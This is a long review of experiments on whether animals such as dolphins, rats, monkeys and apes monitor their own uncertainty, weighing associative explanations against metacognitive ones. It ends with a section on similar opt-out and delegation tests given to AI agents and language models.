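Meta-d′ requires both an answer and a confidence judgement on every trial. The dolphin's task did not provide both, because the dolphin gave no answer on the trials it declined. Measuring meta-d′ would require an animal to answer every time and then, for instance, bet on its answer.

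Meta-d′ doesn't solve the problem of the four averages either. Suppose the animal in the example answered every trial and was confident at levels 1 and 2 but not at levels 3 and 4. It would be confident on 60% of its correct answers and only 20% of its errors. This looks like good self-assessment, but it comes entirely from stimulus difficulty. Researchers who use meta-d′ therefore also need to keep difficulty constant or analyse each level separately.

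### How declining can win by default

In *Metacognition in animals* (2009), Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti modeled the rat experiment without any self-monitoring. Their simulated rat has a noisy impression of how long the sound lasted. It has learned from experience how much food each response tends to bring when it has that impression, and it chooses the response with the highest expected reward.

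At first the model never declined. Even a rat that guesses is right half the time, and half of six pellets is three, exactly what it gets for declining. On all other trials, taking the test pays better. The researchers therefore added risk aversion, which many animals show when they choose between a certain amount of food and a gamble with the same average. In the model, an amount of food A has the subjective value A^c, where c is below 1 for a risk-averse animal. (This c has nothing to do with the criterion.) The rat should then decline when

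P × 6^c < 3^c, that is, when P < (½)^c

where P is the probability that its best answer is correct, given its impression of the sound. If c is 1, P would have to be below one half, which never happens. The value that best fitted the rats was 0.46, which makes (½)^c about 0.73. The simulated rat declines whenever its chance of being right is below about 73%.

This model produces a chosen-forced advantage even within one level. Suppose every trial uses the same sound, which is short but close to the boundary, and the rat acts only on how long it seems. The sound seems clearly short on 50% of trials, just short on 25%, just long on 15% and clearly long on 10%. A rat forced to take the test answers correctly on the first two kinds of trial, for an accuracy of 75%. A rat that declines when the sound seems close to the boundary takes only the clear cases and gets 50 out of every 60 right, or 83%.

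So an advantage within one level rules out an animal that knows only the average for each stimulus, but not one that responds to a noisy impression. The model predicted an advantage for every duration, whereas the rats had one only on the hardest tests. Jozefowiez and colleagues admit the mismatch and note that their model looks more metacognitive than the rats do.

The model also declined too rarely on easy sounds. Putanumonit suggests that the rats had learned three categories, pressing one lever for short sounds and the other for long ones, and declining for medium ones. A rat would hardly ever mistake a two-second sound for a long one, but it might mistake it for a medium one and decline. One rat got over 95% of easy tests right when forced to take them, yet turned down at least half when given the choice, giving up a nearly certain six pellets for three. Learning three categories would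 explain this, whereas a rat that was monitoring its chances should have taken the tests.

Smith's own group proposed a more general model. *The comparative study of metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2008) used it to show the danger of rewarding the uncertainty response. In the model, each of the two main responses is strongest at its own end of the range, where the stimulus is easiest, and weakens toward the middle. Rewards for declining give that response a low strength that is the same for every stimulus. The model makes whichever response is strongest on each trial, so it declines in the middle, where both main responses are weaker than declining. In simulations, it declined more on hard trials and showed a chosen-forced advantage that grew with difficulty.

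This is response competition. The simulated animal has learned nothing about hard trials in particular, and declines on them only because its other tendencies are weak there. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, a 2009 commentary with the same short title as Jozefowiez's article, therefore separate two explanations that people often lump together: the animal has learned to decline in response to particular stimuli, or it has a constant slight tendency to decline whatever the stimulus. Moving the animal to a new task can rule out the first explanation, because links to the old stimuli should be useless there, but not the second, because a constant tendency goes with the animal into any task.

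Crystal had thought that only metacognition could explain why his rats declined hard tests more often and were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. He was planning to test whether the rats would use the decline response in new tasks, but came to think that the model, which has no self-knowledge, undermined the case for metacognition.

### Taking away the feedback and the reward

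Smith concluded instead that experimenters should remove what associative learning needs. In 2006 his group had two monkeys classify boxes of pixels as Sparse or Dense. The monkeys got no feedback until they finished a block of trials. Then they received all the rewards for that block together, followed by all the timeouts, so they had no direct way to tell which answer had earned which consequence.

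One of the two monkeys still declined in a sensible pattern. The boxes came in 26 levels of density, and Sparse was the correct answer for levels 1 to 13. This monkey put the boundary at about level 9 instead, so he called many fairly sparse boxes dense. He was right on 95% of the trials he took at level 6 but only 24% at level 13. He declined equally often at both levels, although he should have declined far more at level 13 if he had been following his history of rewards. He declined most often at level 9, his own boundary, and the rate fell off evenly on either side.

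Smith and colleagues take this as evidence against associative explanations. It is strong evidence against any account in which an animal avoids the stimuli that have brought it the worst results, but weaker evidence against response competition. The monkey had received some immediate feedback on the easiest boxes at both ends when he started each new version of the task. In the 2008 model, the main responses gain their strength at those ends, and that strength spreads inward to similar boxes, so little or no feedback on the difficult boxes would be necessary. If Dense were the stronger response, the two strengths would cross below the true midpoint, and declining would peak at the crossing and fall off evenly around it, as this monkey's did.

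His results also show that any uncertainty he was monitoring came from being torn between two answers. At level 13 he was wrong about three times in four, much worse than guessing, yet he declined much less often than at level 9. Declining did not protect him from mistakes he made consistently, just as it would not protect a person with a firm but false belief.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), combined delayed feedback with new tasks. Monkeys that had learned to judge pixel density then judged the lengths of lines or the roundness of ellipses, and in some of these tasks the number of lit pixels did not indicate the answer. The monkeys still declined the most difficult trials. Associations they had learned with particular densities would not have helped them, though a constant tendency to decline still could have.

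Other experiments took away the reward for declining. In 2006 Beran and colleagues had two rhesus monkeys judge whether an array contained more or fewer dots than a central number that they never saw. The central number varied between 3 and 7 from session to session. A monkey that declined got no food, hint or easy trial, and the next trial was chosen at random. The monkeys still declined most when the number of dots was close to the central number.

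Jozefowiez and colleagues doubted this kind of control. They point out that if a person can win 100 dollars for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, declining for no money is pointless even for someone who knows that they don't know the answer. That is true when errors have no penalty, but in these experiments errors cause delays, so declining can be worthwhile even if it earns nothing itself. A sceptic can then argue that an animal could learn to decline because it avoids timeouts and brings the next food sooner.

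Smith and colleagues reply that declining brings food sooner only if the animal does it on the right trials. An animal that declined every trial would never eat, and one that declined easy trials would get its food more slowly. To benefit from declining, the animal must already have some way to identify the trials it is likely to fail. This is a good argument against reward rate as a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out response competition. In that model, the animal's other responses are weak on those trials, so it declines them without calculating anything.

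### Do these controls suffice?

In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), Le Pelley argued that simple reinforcement learning explains the monkeys' behaviour, including the results with delayed feedback. His simulated animal tracks how much reward each response to each stimulus has brought. According to Crystal, the model reproduces the main findings from the rats, from Couchman's monkeys and from Hampton's memory experiments. Smith, Couchman and Beran disagreed, and in *Animal metacognition* (2014) they wrote that the associative descriptions had failed. Le Pelley published a reply the same year.

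Smith's side also cites species that do badly at declining trials. Six capuchin monkeys learned to make a Middle response to boxes of medium density, and did it well. When the third response instead meant declining the trial, they hardly used it. Beran and colleagues then raised the timeout for an error to 90 seconds, about as long as 30 trials take, and removed the easiest boxes. Five of the six still hardly ever declined. Smith argues that if declining were ordinary associative learning, capuchins should be able to do it, since they are good at such learning.

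The comparison is imperfect because the capuchins could earn food for responding Middle but not for declining, so the responses differed in reward as well as in whatever thinking they required. Crystal also cites a 2016 study in which capuchins did adjust their use of an uncertainty response to the risk. Still, the capuchins show that an animal can learn a category for medium stimuli without using an uncertainty response. This makes Putanumonit's suggestion about the rats more plausible, because the rats earned food for declining just as the capuchins did for responding Middle.

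Smith's most damaging argument is about the models themselves. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) fitted two models to about 3,000 trials from a macaque named Murph, who judged boxes at 60 levels of density. In the associative model, declining had a constant strength, and Murph declined when the other responses were weaker. In the metacognitive model, he monitored his uncertainty and declined whenever his impression fell between two criteria he had set. Each model had two adjustable numbers to fit 180 proportions, one for each of three responses at each of the 60 levels. The associative model was off by 0.019 on average and the metacognitive model by 0.014.

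They then fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions. The two models' predictions differed by an average of 0.0013. Raising the constant strength of declining in the associative model had the same effect as moving the criteria apart in the metacognitive model. The models were mathematically equivalent, so neither could show what was happening in Murph's mind.

Yet many readers had treated the associative model as decisive. The paper reports that editors had recommended rejecting papers because such a model fitted the data, and that one distinguished colleague described a "conversion experience" against animal metacognition. It argues that modellers were committing a fallacy, because an associative model will fit if an animal learns by association, but a good fit does not prove that the animal learns that way.

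That criticism is correct, but it doesn't refute Crystal's position. He needs only the weaker claim that a process without metacognition could have produced the data. Both explanations predict Murph's choices equally well, so the data give no one a reason to change their mind about whether monkeys monitor their uncertainty.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a recent review, reports a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the primates' behaviour, but acknowledges that none of the experimental designs it lists entirely rules out other explanations. Beran (2019), who helped run many of these experiments, agrees that challenges remain. Crystal objects to settling the question by consensus. He and Jozefowiez's group want a step-by-step working model of metacognition, so that researchers can look for an experiment in which its predictions differ from those of the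 associative models.

Tasks in which an animal judges tones or pixels are unlikely to separate monitoring from response competition. The impression that makes the animal unsure also determines how strongly it tends to give either answer, so both explanations predict nearly the same choices. An experiment is more likely to separate them if the animal must decide whether to take the test before it sees the possible answers, as the monkeys did in Hampton's memory experiments.

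## Public and private cues: how animal researchers excluded the alternatives

Hampton explains the difference between private and public cues with two questions that a psychologist might be asked. A colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. She would probably try to recall it, and answer according to whether it came to mind. Then a friend asks whether she could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. She hasn't heard the question, so she has nothing to recall, but she can safely say yes because she is an expert and the child is six. The friend could predict how she would do with the child's question about as well as she could, but he could not tell whether she would remember the book title.

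An animal can decline the right trials using either kind of cue, so researchers look for private cues by elimination. They identify the public cues the animal might be using and change the experiment to rule them out. Hampton uses "introspection" to mean the use of private cues, and he lists three alternative explanations: cues in the environment, cues from the animal's own behaviour, and response competition. He doubts that his list is complete, so an experiment that excludes all three makes introspection more likely without proving it.

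### Three rivals and their controls

The pitch of a tone, the similarity of two pictures and the length of a delay are environmental cues. Hampton proposes a transfer test to check whether Smith's dolphin had learned to decline tones near 2,100 Hz. The high tone would now be 3,100 Hz, and the low tones would run from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that had learned to decline particular tones would have to learn a new set by trial and error, while one that declined when unsure should decline the tones just below 3,100 Hz from the start. The earliest trials matter most, because with enough practice the dolphin would behave the same way in either case.

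Researchers can also hide the difficulty of a trial. In a 1998 experiment by Smith, Shields and Washburn's group, monkeys saw four polygons one after another and then had to indicate whether a test polygon had been among them. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list best. They declined the test more often when the polygon came from the middle of the list, although nothing on the screen showed its original position. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five images and were tested on which of two had appeared first. They were less accurate when the two had appeared close together, and they declined more of those tests. They could have used the gap between the images as a cue only if they remembered it.

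An animal's own behaviour can also be a cue, as the dolphin's wavering may have been. Monkeys often look back and forth between pictures before choosing one, and slow responses are more often wrong. In the polygon experiment, a monkey called Baker declined most often when the test polygon had not been on the list, although he was good at those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether he was slow on them. If he was, he may have been using his own hesitation as a cue to decline, even where it didn't mean he was about to make a mistake.

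Experimenters control for behavioural cues by making the animal decide whether to take the test before it appears, since the animal can't hesitate between answers it hasn't seen. This also excludes response competition, because the animal decides and answers at different times. Asking for a judgement after the answer also separates the two, but by then the animal may have noticed its own hesitation.

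### Hampton's memory experiment

In 2001 Hampton published an experiment that combined these controls. Two rhesus monkeys worked at a touchscreen. On each trial a monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out of several. During training, Hampton had gradually lengthened the delay until the monkeys did better than chance but still made mistakes.

At the end of the delay, before the test pictures appeared, the monkey chose whether to take the test. If it took the test and answered correctly, it received a favourite food. If it declined, it always received a food it liked less. On forced trials, Hampton offered only the test.

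The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on forced ones. When Hampton weakened their memory with longer delays, they declined tests more often. On other trials he left out the first picture, so they had nothing to remember, and they declined the great majority of these tests. One monkey met Hampton's criteria under all conditions, and the other did in all but one.

Crystal reproduces the data from a monkey whose advantage in accuracy on chosen tests over forced ones grew as the delay lengthened. Memory monitoring would have this effect. Suppose a test has four pictures, and a monkey remembers the right one on 90% of trials after a short delay and 40% after a long one, guessing on the rest. If it had to take every test, it would get 92.5% right after short delays and 55% after long ones. If it took only the tests for which it remembered the picture, it would get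 them all right at both delays, so its advantage would grow from 7.5 to 45 percentage points. A monkey that decided only by the length of the delay would have no advantage at any single delay.

Environmental cues are an unlikely explanation, because the monkeys saw new pictures every day and still declined appropriately when Hampton changed the delay or left out the first picture. The trials without a first picture are less conclusive, because anyone watching the screen could see that no picture had appeared and predict that the monkey would fail. The missing picture was therefore a public cue, even if the monkeys had not learned to decline in response to it. An observer could not have told on which of two trials with the same delay the monkey had forgotten the picture, so an advantage within a single delay is better evidence of a private cue.

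Hampton raises another explanation, which the trials without a picture help rule out. A monkey might be attentive on some trials and inattentive on others, and might recognise which from its posture or how alert it is. It would remember less when inattentive and could learn to decline the test on those trials without checking its memory. This would produce an advantage even within a single delay. But it wouldn't explain why the monkeys declined when no picture had appeared, unless seeing a picture is what makes a monkey attentive.

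Learning from rewards may still play a part, as it does in Le Pelley's model, but an animal has to learn to decline in response to something. If two trials have the same delay and look alike until the monkey chooses, whatever makes it decline one and accept the other must be in the monkey. Hampton thinks an animal may learn to respond to a private state by the same rules as it learns to respond to a light. His experiment does not show whether that state is a bare signal that some memory is present, the vividness of the picture the monkey recalls, or a memory of the occasion when it saw the picture.

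### Looking into tubes

Hampton's monkeys needed a lot of training, but in 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised a test that needs very little. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, in full view of the subject or behind a barrier. The subject may choose only one tube, but can bend down and look through them first. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. In 2004, Hampton, Zivin and Murray found the same with rhesus monkeys.

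The food was equally likely to be in any of the four tubes, whether or not the monkeys had seen it hidden, so no particular tube could serve as a cue to look. The researchers also ran few test trials, which gave the monkeys little chance to learn when looking would help. However, the monkeys could look and choose at nearly the same time. A monkey that knows where the food is may reach for it first, while one that doesn't know has no strong urge to reach and ends up looking around. Hampton therefore considers this response competition a possible explanation of the result.

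Later experiments make response competition a less likely explanation, at least in apes. If it were correct, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and reduce looking. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Call found that apes did more unnecessary looking when the food was better, as a careful animal might if it had more to lose. The review cautions that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food. When researchers made it harder to look, apes looked much less if they had seen the food being hidden, but kept looking if they had not.

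Another possibility is that apes just search until they see food. Call tested this by shaking the tube so the food rattled. Apes that could use the sound to locate the food looked less often, even though they had not seen it.

Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos tested 120 semiwild rhesus monkeys in an experiment described in Scientific American. Each monkey took part only once, so it could not learn from repeated trials. Some monkeys faced two tubes arranged in a V, with food in one of them, and could check both from where the tubes met. Others faced a single tube with food at one end, and going to the same central spot did not help them find it. Monkeys that had been blocked from seeing where the food went tended to look from the centre of the V, but only occasionally went to the centre with the single tube. If they had gone there only because they had no strong urge to go anywhere else,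 they should have tended to do so with the single tube as well.

### Betting on an answer

Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace separated the responses in the other order. In their 2007 experiment, monkeys answered first and then bet on whether they were right, before finding out. A full bank of tokens on the screen earned them food. In the version that Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019) describe in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, a high bet wins three tokens after a correct answer and loses three after a wrong one. A low bet wins one token either way. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, a high bet is worth more on average when

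3p − 3(1 − p) > 1, that is, when p > 2/3.

Kornell's monkeys bet high more often when they were right. They first learned to bet on their judgements of what they saw, and then bet sensibly on a memory test too. In that test, as *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes it, the monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine.

The monkeys bet after they had answered, so response competition could not explain their bets. Cues tied to the original stimuli could not explain them either, because the monkeys transferred their betting to the memory test. But Kornell and colleagues found that the monkeys took longer over wrong answers and bet less after long response times. If wrong answers tend to be slower in both tasks, a monkey could carry a rule such as "bet low after a slow answer" from one task to the other. Successful transfer therefore doesn't rule out a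 public cue that the two tasks share, such as response time.

More recent work suggests that monkeys don't need to rely on their response times. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection in monkeys*, four monkeys showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward. All four had a meta-d′ above zero in both memory and perception, meaning that their confidence predicted their accuracy to some extent. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, they began to use response time as a cue only when the researchers disrupted activity in part of the prefrontal cortex.

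Beran and colleagues tested chimpanzees on a task that did not require them to learn a bet. A chimpanzee answered a memory question at a computer, and if the answer was correct, a dispenser elsewhere released food, which was lost if the chimpanzee did not get there in time. The chimpanzees set off before hearing whether they were right more often after correct answers than after wrong ones. As with the betting task, they may have been judging by how quickly they had answered.

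The table gives Hampton's verdicts from 2009 on which rivals could explain each result.

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and lists of polygons (1998) | Excluded | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and tubes (2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats and sound durations (2007) | Possible | Unlikely | Excluded |
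| Monkeys and bets (2007) | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Hampton's monkeys (2001) | Excluded | Unlikely | Excluded |

Hampton rates his own experiment best, so readers may want to discount his verdict a little, but his reasons are features of the design that anyone can check. Each rival explanation fails in at least one row, but combining the rows would rule them all out only if monkeys did every task in the same way, and they may use hesitation in one and memory in another.

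### Seven explanations in one set of experiments

Benjamin Basile, Hampton and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2015 paper by testing seven explanations with a single task. Monkeys at a computer chose either to take a memory test immediately or to see the answer again first, a computerised equivalent of looking into the tubes. Besides memory monitoring, the researchers considered whether the monkeys:

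- responded to their own behaviour, such as hesitation
- had learned a fixed routine of responses
- reacted to surprise when an expected event did not happen
- looked again only because no other response was strong enough to compete
- searched by default until they found the answer
- kept track of the answer with their posture

The last possibility has a precedent in early experiments on delayed responses. Animals saw a light come on above one of several doors and had to remember which door to approach. Some of them simply kept facing it until the experimenter let them go. An animal doing this could behave as if it knew whether it remembered the correct door, when it was only responding to the direction it was facing.

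Basile and colleagues found no support for any of the six alternatives and repeated support for memory monitoring. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether it had faded naturally or the researchers had weakened it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* accepts that the experiments ruled out the alternatives. The experiments are stronger evidence than any one earlier study because the same behaviour passed all the controls. They support a fairly modest conclusion, that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue.

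Researchers can also test for a private cue by changing the animal's memory directly. David Washburn and colleagues disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and the monkey still used the decline response appropriately. This comes close to the ideal experiment because the researchers changed what the monkey remembered without changing what was on the screen, though they tested only one monkey.

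### Giving monkeys something else to remember

If monkeys decline only because their other responses are weak, declining should need no extra mental effort. In 2013 Smith, Coutinho, Church and Beran tested this with four macaques that classified boxes of pixels as sparse or dense, with the option to decline. On some trials the monkeys also had to remember something else. This extra memory load disrupted declining far more than it disrupted the sparse and dense responses, or a Middle response for boxes of medium density.

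The Middle response is an especially useful comparison because both responses belong to the middle of the range, where the boxes are hardest to classify as sparse or dense. An account based on the stimuli alone therefore gives no reason to expect a difference between them. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, infers that judging a decision relies on largely different processes from making it. He also expects metacognition only in animals with a good capacity for executive control, the ability to direct attention and hold information in mind. But a process can be demanding without being about the animal's own mind. The experiment makes response competition less plausible but does not show what the monkeys were using their working memory for.

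### Capuchins

Capuchins, the South American monkeys that seldom used the uncertainty response in Smith and Beran's experiments, have also done poorly on tests in which they can look into tubes for hidden food. Annika Paukner and colleagues found that they looked into transparent tubes, although they could see the food without doing so, and into bent opaque tubes that could never show them where it was. In a 2009 study by Basile and colleagues, however, three of five capuchins looked significantly less often when they had seen where the food was hidden. When looking took more effort, capuchins looked less whether or not they knew where the food was, while apes and macaques cut back mainly when they already knew.

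In a memory experiment by Kazuo Fujita, two capuchins declined tests more often after longer delays. Only one was more accurate on tests it had chosen than on forced ones. The other may have been responding only to the length of the delay. Both accepted many tests that they were likely to fail.

Capuchins may have failed these tests because the tests suit them badly, rather than because they lack metacognition. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* notes that capuchins tolerate risk well, which would make them less likely to decline a test, and that they searched better when there were fewer cups to search. Some capuchins also passed the test in which the animal has to walk to the food dispenser before finding out whether it was right, though they were less precise than chimpanzees.

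### Does using a private cue require a thought about it?

Suppose that a monkey does decline because its memory is weak. Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that it still may not be thinking about its memory. He explains the experiments by first-order states, such as beliefs and desires about food and pictures, instead of second-order states, such as a belief about one's own belief. Applied to Hampton's experiment, the argument runs roughly as follows:

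1. Beliefs and desires vary in strength.
2. An animal's motivation to act depends on how much it wants an outcome and how strongly it expects the action to bring it about.
3. If it barely remembers the picture, it has only a weak expectation of earning its favourite food by taking the test.
4. The other food is certain, so the animal is more strongly motivated to decline.

A weak memory affects what the animal does, but the animal doesn't have to represent that its memory is weak. In later work with J. Brendan Ritchie and David Williams, Carruthers added that animals may be judging risk, or reacting to anxiety or curiosity. An animal that feels anxious on a hard trial can escape by declining it, without realizing that the feeling comes from not knowing something. The psychologist Josef Perner describes the difficulty as distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

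A 2014 experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two views. Monkeys classified pixel boxes and put one token in a bank for each correct answer, but a mistake emptied the bank. They could cash out at any time, even while looking at the next box. When they had more tokens in the bank, they cashed out on a wider range of difficult boxes. In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*, Englund and Beran conclude that the monkeys were monitoring both their confidence and the stakes.

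But the same behaviour follows from weighing a risk. Suppose a monkey has n tokens and is deciding whether to classify one more box before cashing out. If it answers, it expects p(n + 1) tokens, where p is its chance of being right, compared with n if it cashes out now. It should answer only if

p > n ÷ (n + 1).

With one token in the bank, the monkey needs a 50% chance of success to break even. With three tokens it needs 75%, and with nine it needs 90%. To follow this rule, the monkey needs a state that varies with its chance of success, but not the concept of confidence.

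Englund and Beran reply partly by questioning the standard. If an animal must declare that it is representing its own mental state, no species without language could pass. They prefer a definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, on which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states and uses the information to control its behaviour, even if it does not represent them as mental states. Englund and Beran think that primates meet most of this definition, but are agnostic about whether the process is truly representational. They therefore disagree little with Carruthers about what the monkeys do, and mainly about what to call it.

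Brain experiments provide stronger evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which the strength of a memory acts directly on the animal's bet. Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily deactivated parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys' memory was unaffected, but they became worse at betting on whether they had remembered correctly. This is hard to explain if memory strength acts directly on the bet, so some further process must use the memory to guide it. Carruthers could answer that this process judges risk, so the result doesn't show that monkeys have thoughts about their memories.

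Englund and Beran also point to an experiment on self-control. Chimpanzees watched food pile up and could take it at any time, but taking it stopped any more from arriving. They had toys to play with while they waited. Three of four chimpanzees played with the toys more when the food was within reach than when it was out of reach and they had to wait. The toys were the same in both conditions, so their presence alone can't explain the difference. Englund and Beran suggest that the chimpanzees knew they might give in and were distracting themselves. But a first-order explanation is again possible, in which temptation is unpleasant and toys relieve it.

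### When confidence follows the wrong cue

People often judge their own memory by indirect signs. In a 2008 study by Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel, people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but they remembered both equally well. Psychologists call this a metacognitive illusion and explain it by the fact that large print is easier to take in. Ease is usually a helpful sign, since things that are easy to see or bring to mind are often easier to remember. Researchers who demand that animals inspect their memories directly may therefore hold them to a standard that people often fail to meet.

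Stephen Ferrigno, Kornell and Jessica Cantlon found a similar illusion in monkeys in 2017. Monkeys had to match line drawings and bet on their answers, before or after the test. The drawings were black on white in half the trials and light grey on white in the other half. The monkeys were equally accurate with both, but bet high slightly more often on the black ones.

Ferrigno and colleagues analysed only the trials that the monkeys got right to see what else might influence the bets. The monkeys bet high more often when the picture had more edges or differed more from the other pictures in the set. When they bet after answering, they also bet high less often if the wrong options looked similar to the right one. These effects held after accounting for response time. Unlike contrast, these features were correlated with accuracy, so they would usually have been useful cues.

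Learning from reward could explain the contrast illusion even though the monkeys lost tokens because of it. An animal may learn a cue where it is useful and go on using it where it isn't, and the monkeys had plenty of experience in which the look of a picture predicted success. So Ferrigno and colleagues go too far when they argue that the lost tokens exclude this explanation. Their results show that the monkeys' bets depended partly on public cues, such as whether a drawing was black, which anyone can see. The results don't rule out private cues, since people have those too and still fall for the illusion.

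Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, tried to replicate the effect and could not. They began with 17 capuchins and five rhesus macaques. A high bet led to four pellets for a correct answer or a 30-second timeout for a mistake, while a low bet led to two pellets or a 10-second timeout. Neither enlarging the pictures nor replacing some colourful ones with confusing red shapes changed how the monkeys bet, although accuracy fell from 76% on the pictures to 28% on the shapes. In the last phase, which used the shapes, 12 of the 15 remaining monkeys bet high at least 90% of the time, and two bet low at least 90% of the time.

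A monkey that always bets the same way can't show an illusion, so these results are not a strong failure to replicate. They do show that monkeys can place bets for thousands of trials without using them to express confidence. The rewards may be part of the reason. About 70% of trials used the colourful pictures. If a trial took about 15 seconds apart from timeouts, a monkey that always bet high would have earned about 5.6 pellets a minute. One that bet low only on the shapes would have earned about 6.2, so there was little to gain from switching. But a monkey that always bet low would have earned only 3.9, so the rewards can't explain the two capuchins that did so. Beran and Friedlein suspect that placing a bet while holding a picture in memory was too demanding.

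### How reviewers judge the evidence

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* rates the evidence by species. It gives its highest rating to chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques, which have succeeded in more than one kind of test with suitable controls. Bonobos, Japanese and lion-tailed macaques, Guinea baboons and capuchins get a moderate rating, because their results are mixed or come from a single kind of test. Lemurs get the lowest rating, based on one study that used transparent tubes, because they may not have understood the tubes.

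The rating for apes seems generous. Most of the evidence comes from studies with tubes and cups, and the review says that response competition remains a valid explanation of most tube studies. When orangutans and gorillas had to decide whether to decline a memory test before it began, only one animal in each experiment declined appropriately. Rhesus macaques have passed tests with much stricter controls, but usually after long training on computers, so a difference in ratings between species may partly reflect how researchers tested them.

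Among non-primates, Hampton considers the evidence relatively weak for pigeons and dogs and comparatively strong for rats. In 2019 he concluded that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive", that some of their metacognition appears to use private cues, and that they transfer it between tasks "at least weakly". He would accept a difference between species as real only after researchers had put similar effort into testing each species and had adapted the tests to each one.

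## Opt-out tests given to language models

Researchers can easily give a machine an uncertainty response by adding one more option and recording when the machine chooses it. Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, did this with two kinds of AI system, using a task much like the dolphin's. Some were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a task from scratch through rewards and penalties. The others were vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The systems had to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity. They received a reward for a correct choice and a punishment for a wrong one, and could also decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined as the stimuli became more alike, and found limited evidence that they monitored their own uncertainty.

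Similarity is a public cue, so even strong results would have been open to the same objection as those from Smith's dolphin. But reinforcement-learning agents could still help show what reward alone can teach, because an experimenter knows every reward the agent has received and can inspect its network afterwards. If an agent declined trials in the same pattern as a monkey, and its network contained only links between stimuli and responses, the monkey's pattern would be weaker evidence of monitoring.

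### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed two games for language models and tested 17 models from six developers, released between early 2024 and August 2025. Before either game, each model took a baseline test made up of forced trials, in which it had to answer every question. The test used 447 multiple-choice questions in advanced science from the GPQA set and 500 short-answer questions about obscure facts from the SimpleQA set. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones.

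In the Delegate Game, the prompt opens with an invented record of 50 earlier questions. The record shows whether a teammate got each question right, but it gives the model's own answers without marking them right or wrong. The model then sees new questions and must either answer each one or pass it to the teammate, so that the team gets as many right as possible. It gets no feedback, so it can't learn during the game which questions to avoid.

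A model could still delegate sensibly based on how hard the questions look. Ackerman therefore measured surface signs of difficulty: the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question, the share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, how hard people had rated them. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right. A model that imitates human doubt should delegate the questions it predicts people will get wrong.

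To remove the influence of these signs, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third is held constant. With a single control, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

where r is the ordinary correlation between two things, x is whether the model was right at baseline, y is whether it chose to answer in the game, and z is how easy the question looks. Suppose x and y correlate at 0.30, and each correlates at 0.50 with z. The partial correlation is then (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.07. Nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge would have come from the look of the question.

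The highest partial correlation in the study, for any model on any question set, was 0.3. Many models scored significantly above zero on some of the sets, but few did on all four. Newer models tended to do better.

This is a harsh measure, because a model's internal signal of confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. A model could follow that signal perfectly and still delegate the wrong questions. Ackerman therefore also compared each decision with the entropy of the model's answer at baseline, which comes closer to measuring how well the model uses the signal it has. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this measure.

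Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gained much from delegating. Together, the model and its teammate scored 5.4 percentage points higher on GPQA, and 8.6 higher on SimpleQA, than the better of the two scored alone. Delegating at random would only give an average of their two accuracies, but delegating by topic can beat both. Suppose a test has equal numbers of physics and chemistry questions, the model gets 80% of the physics and 20% of the chemistry right, and the teammate gets half of each. If the model hands all the chemistry questions to the teammate, the team scores 65%, although either alone would score 50%. A team score above both members' scores is therefore good evidence that the model delegated usefully, but not that it used a private cue.

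Many models had a strong bias toward one option. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned toward answering, and some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had been right every time. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report from the same project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. These differences in criterion can hide a model's sensitivity. In that report, 8 of 11 models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they chose to answer than on the whole set, but this was true of only 2 models on SimpleQA. Much of the gap came from models that delegated too much or too little, and from questions that models answered correctly at baseline but incorrectly in the game. When the researchers correlated each decision with baseline correctness, most models did significantly better than chance on all four question sets.

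Models often used surface signs badly. For nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more where they were more accurate. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, for instance, although they did better than average on them.

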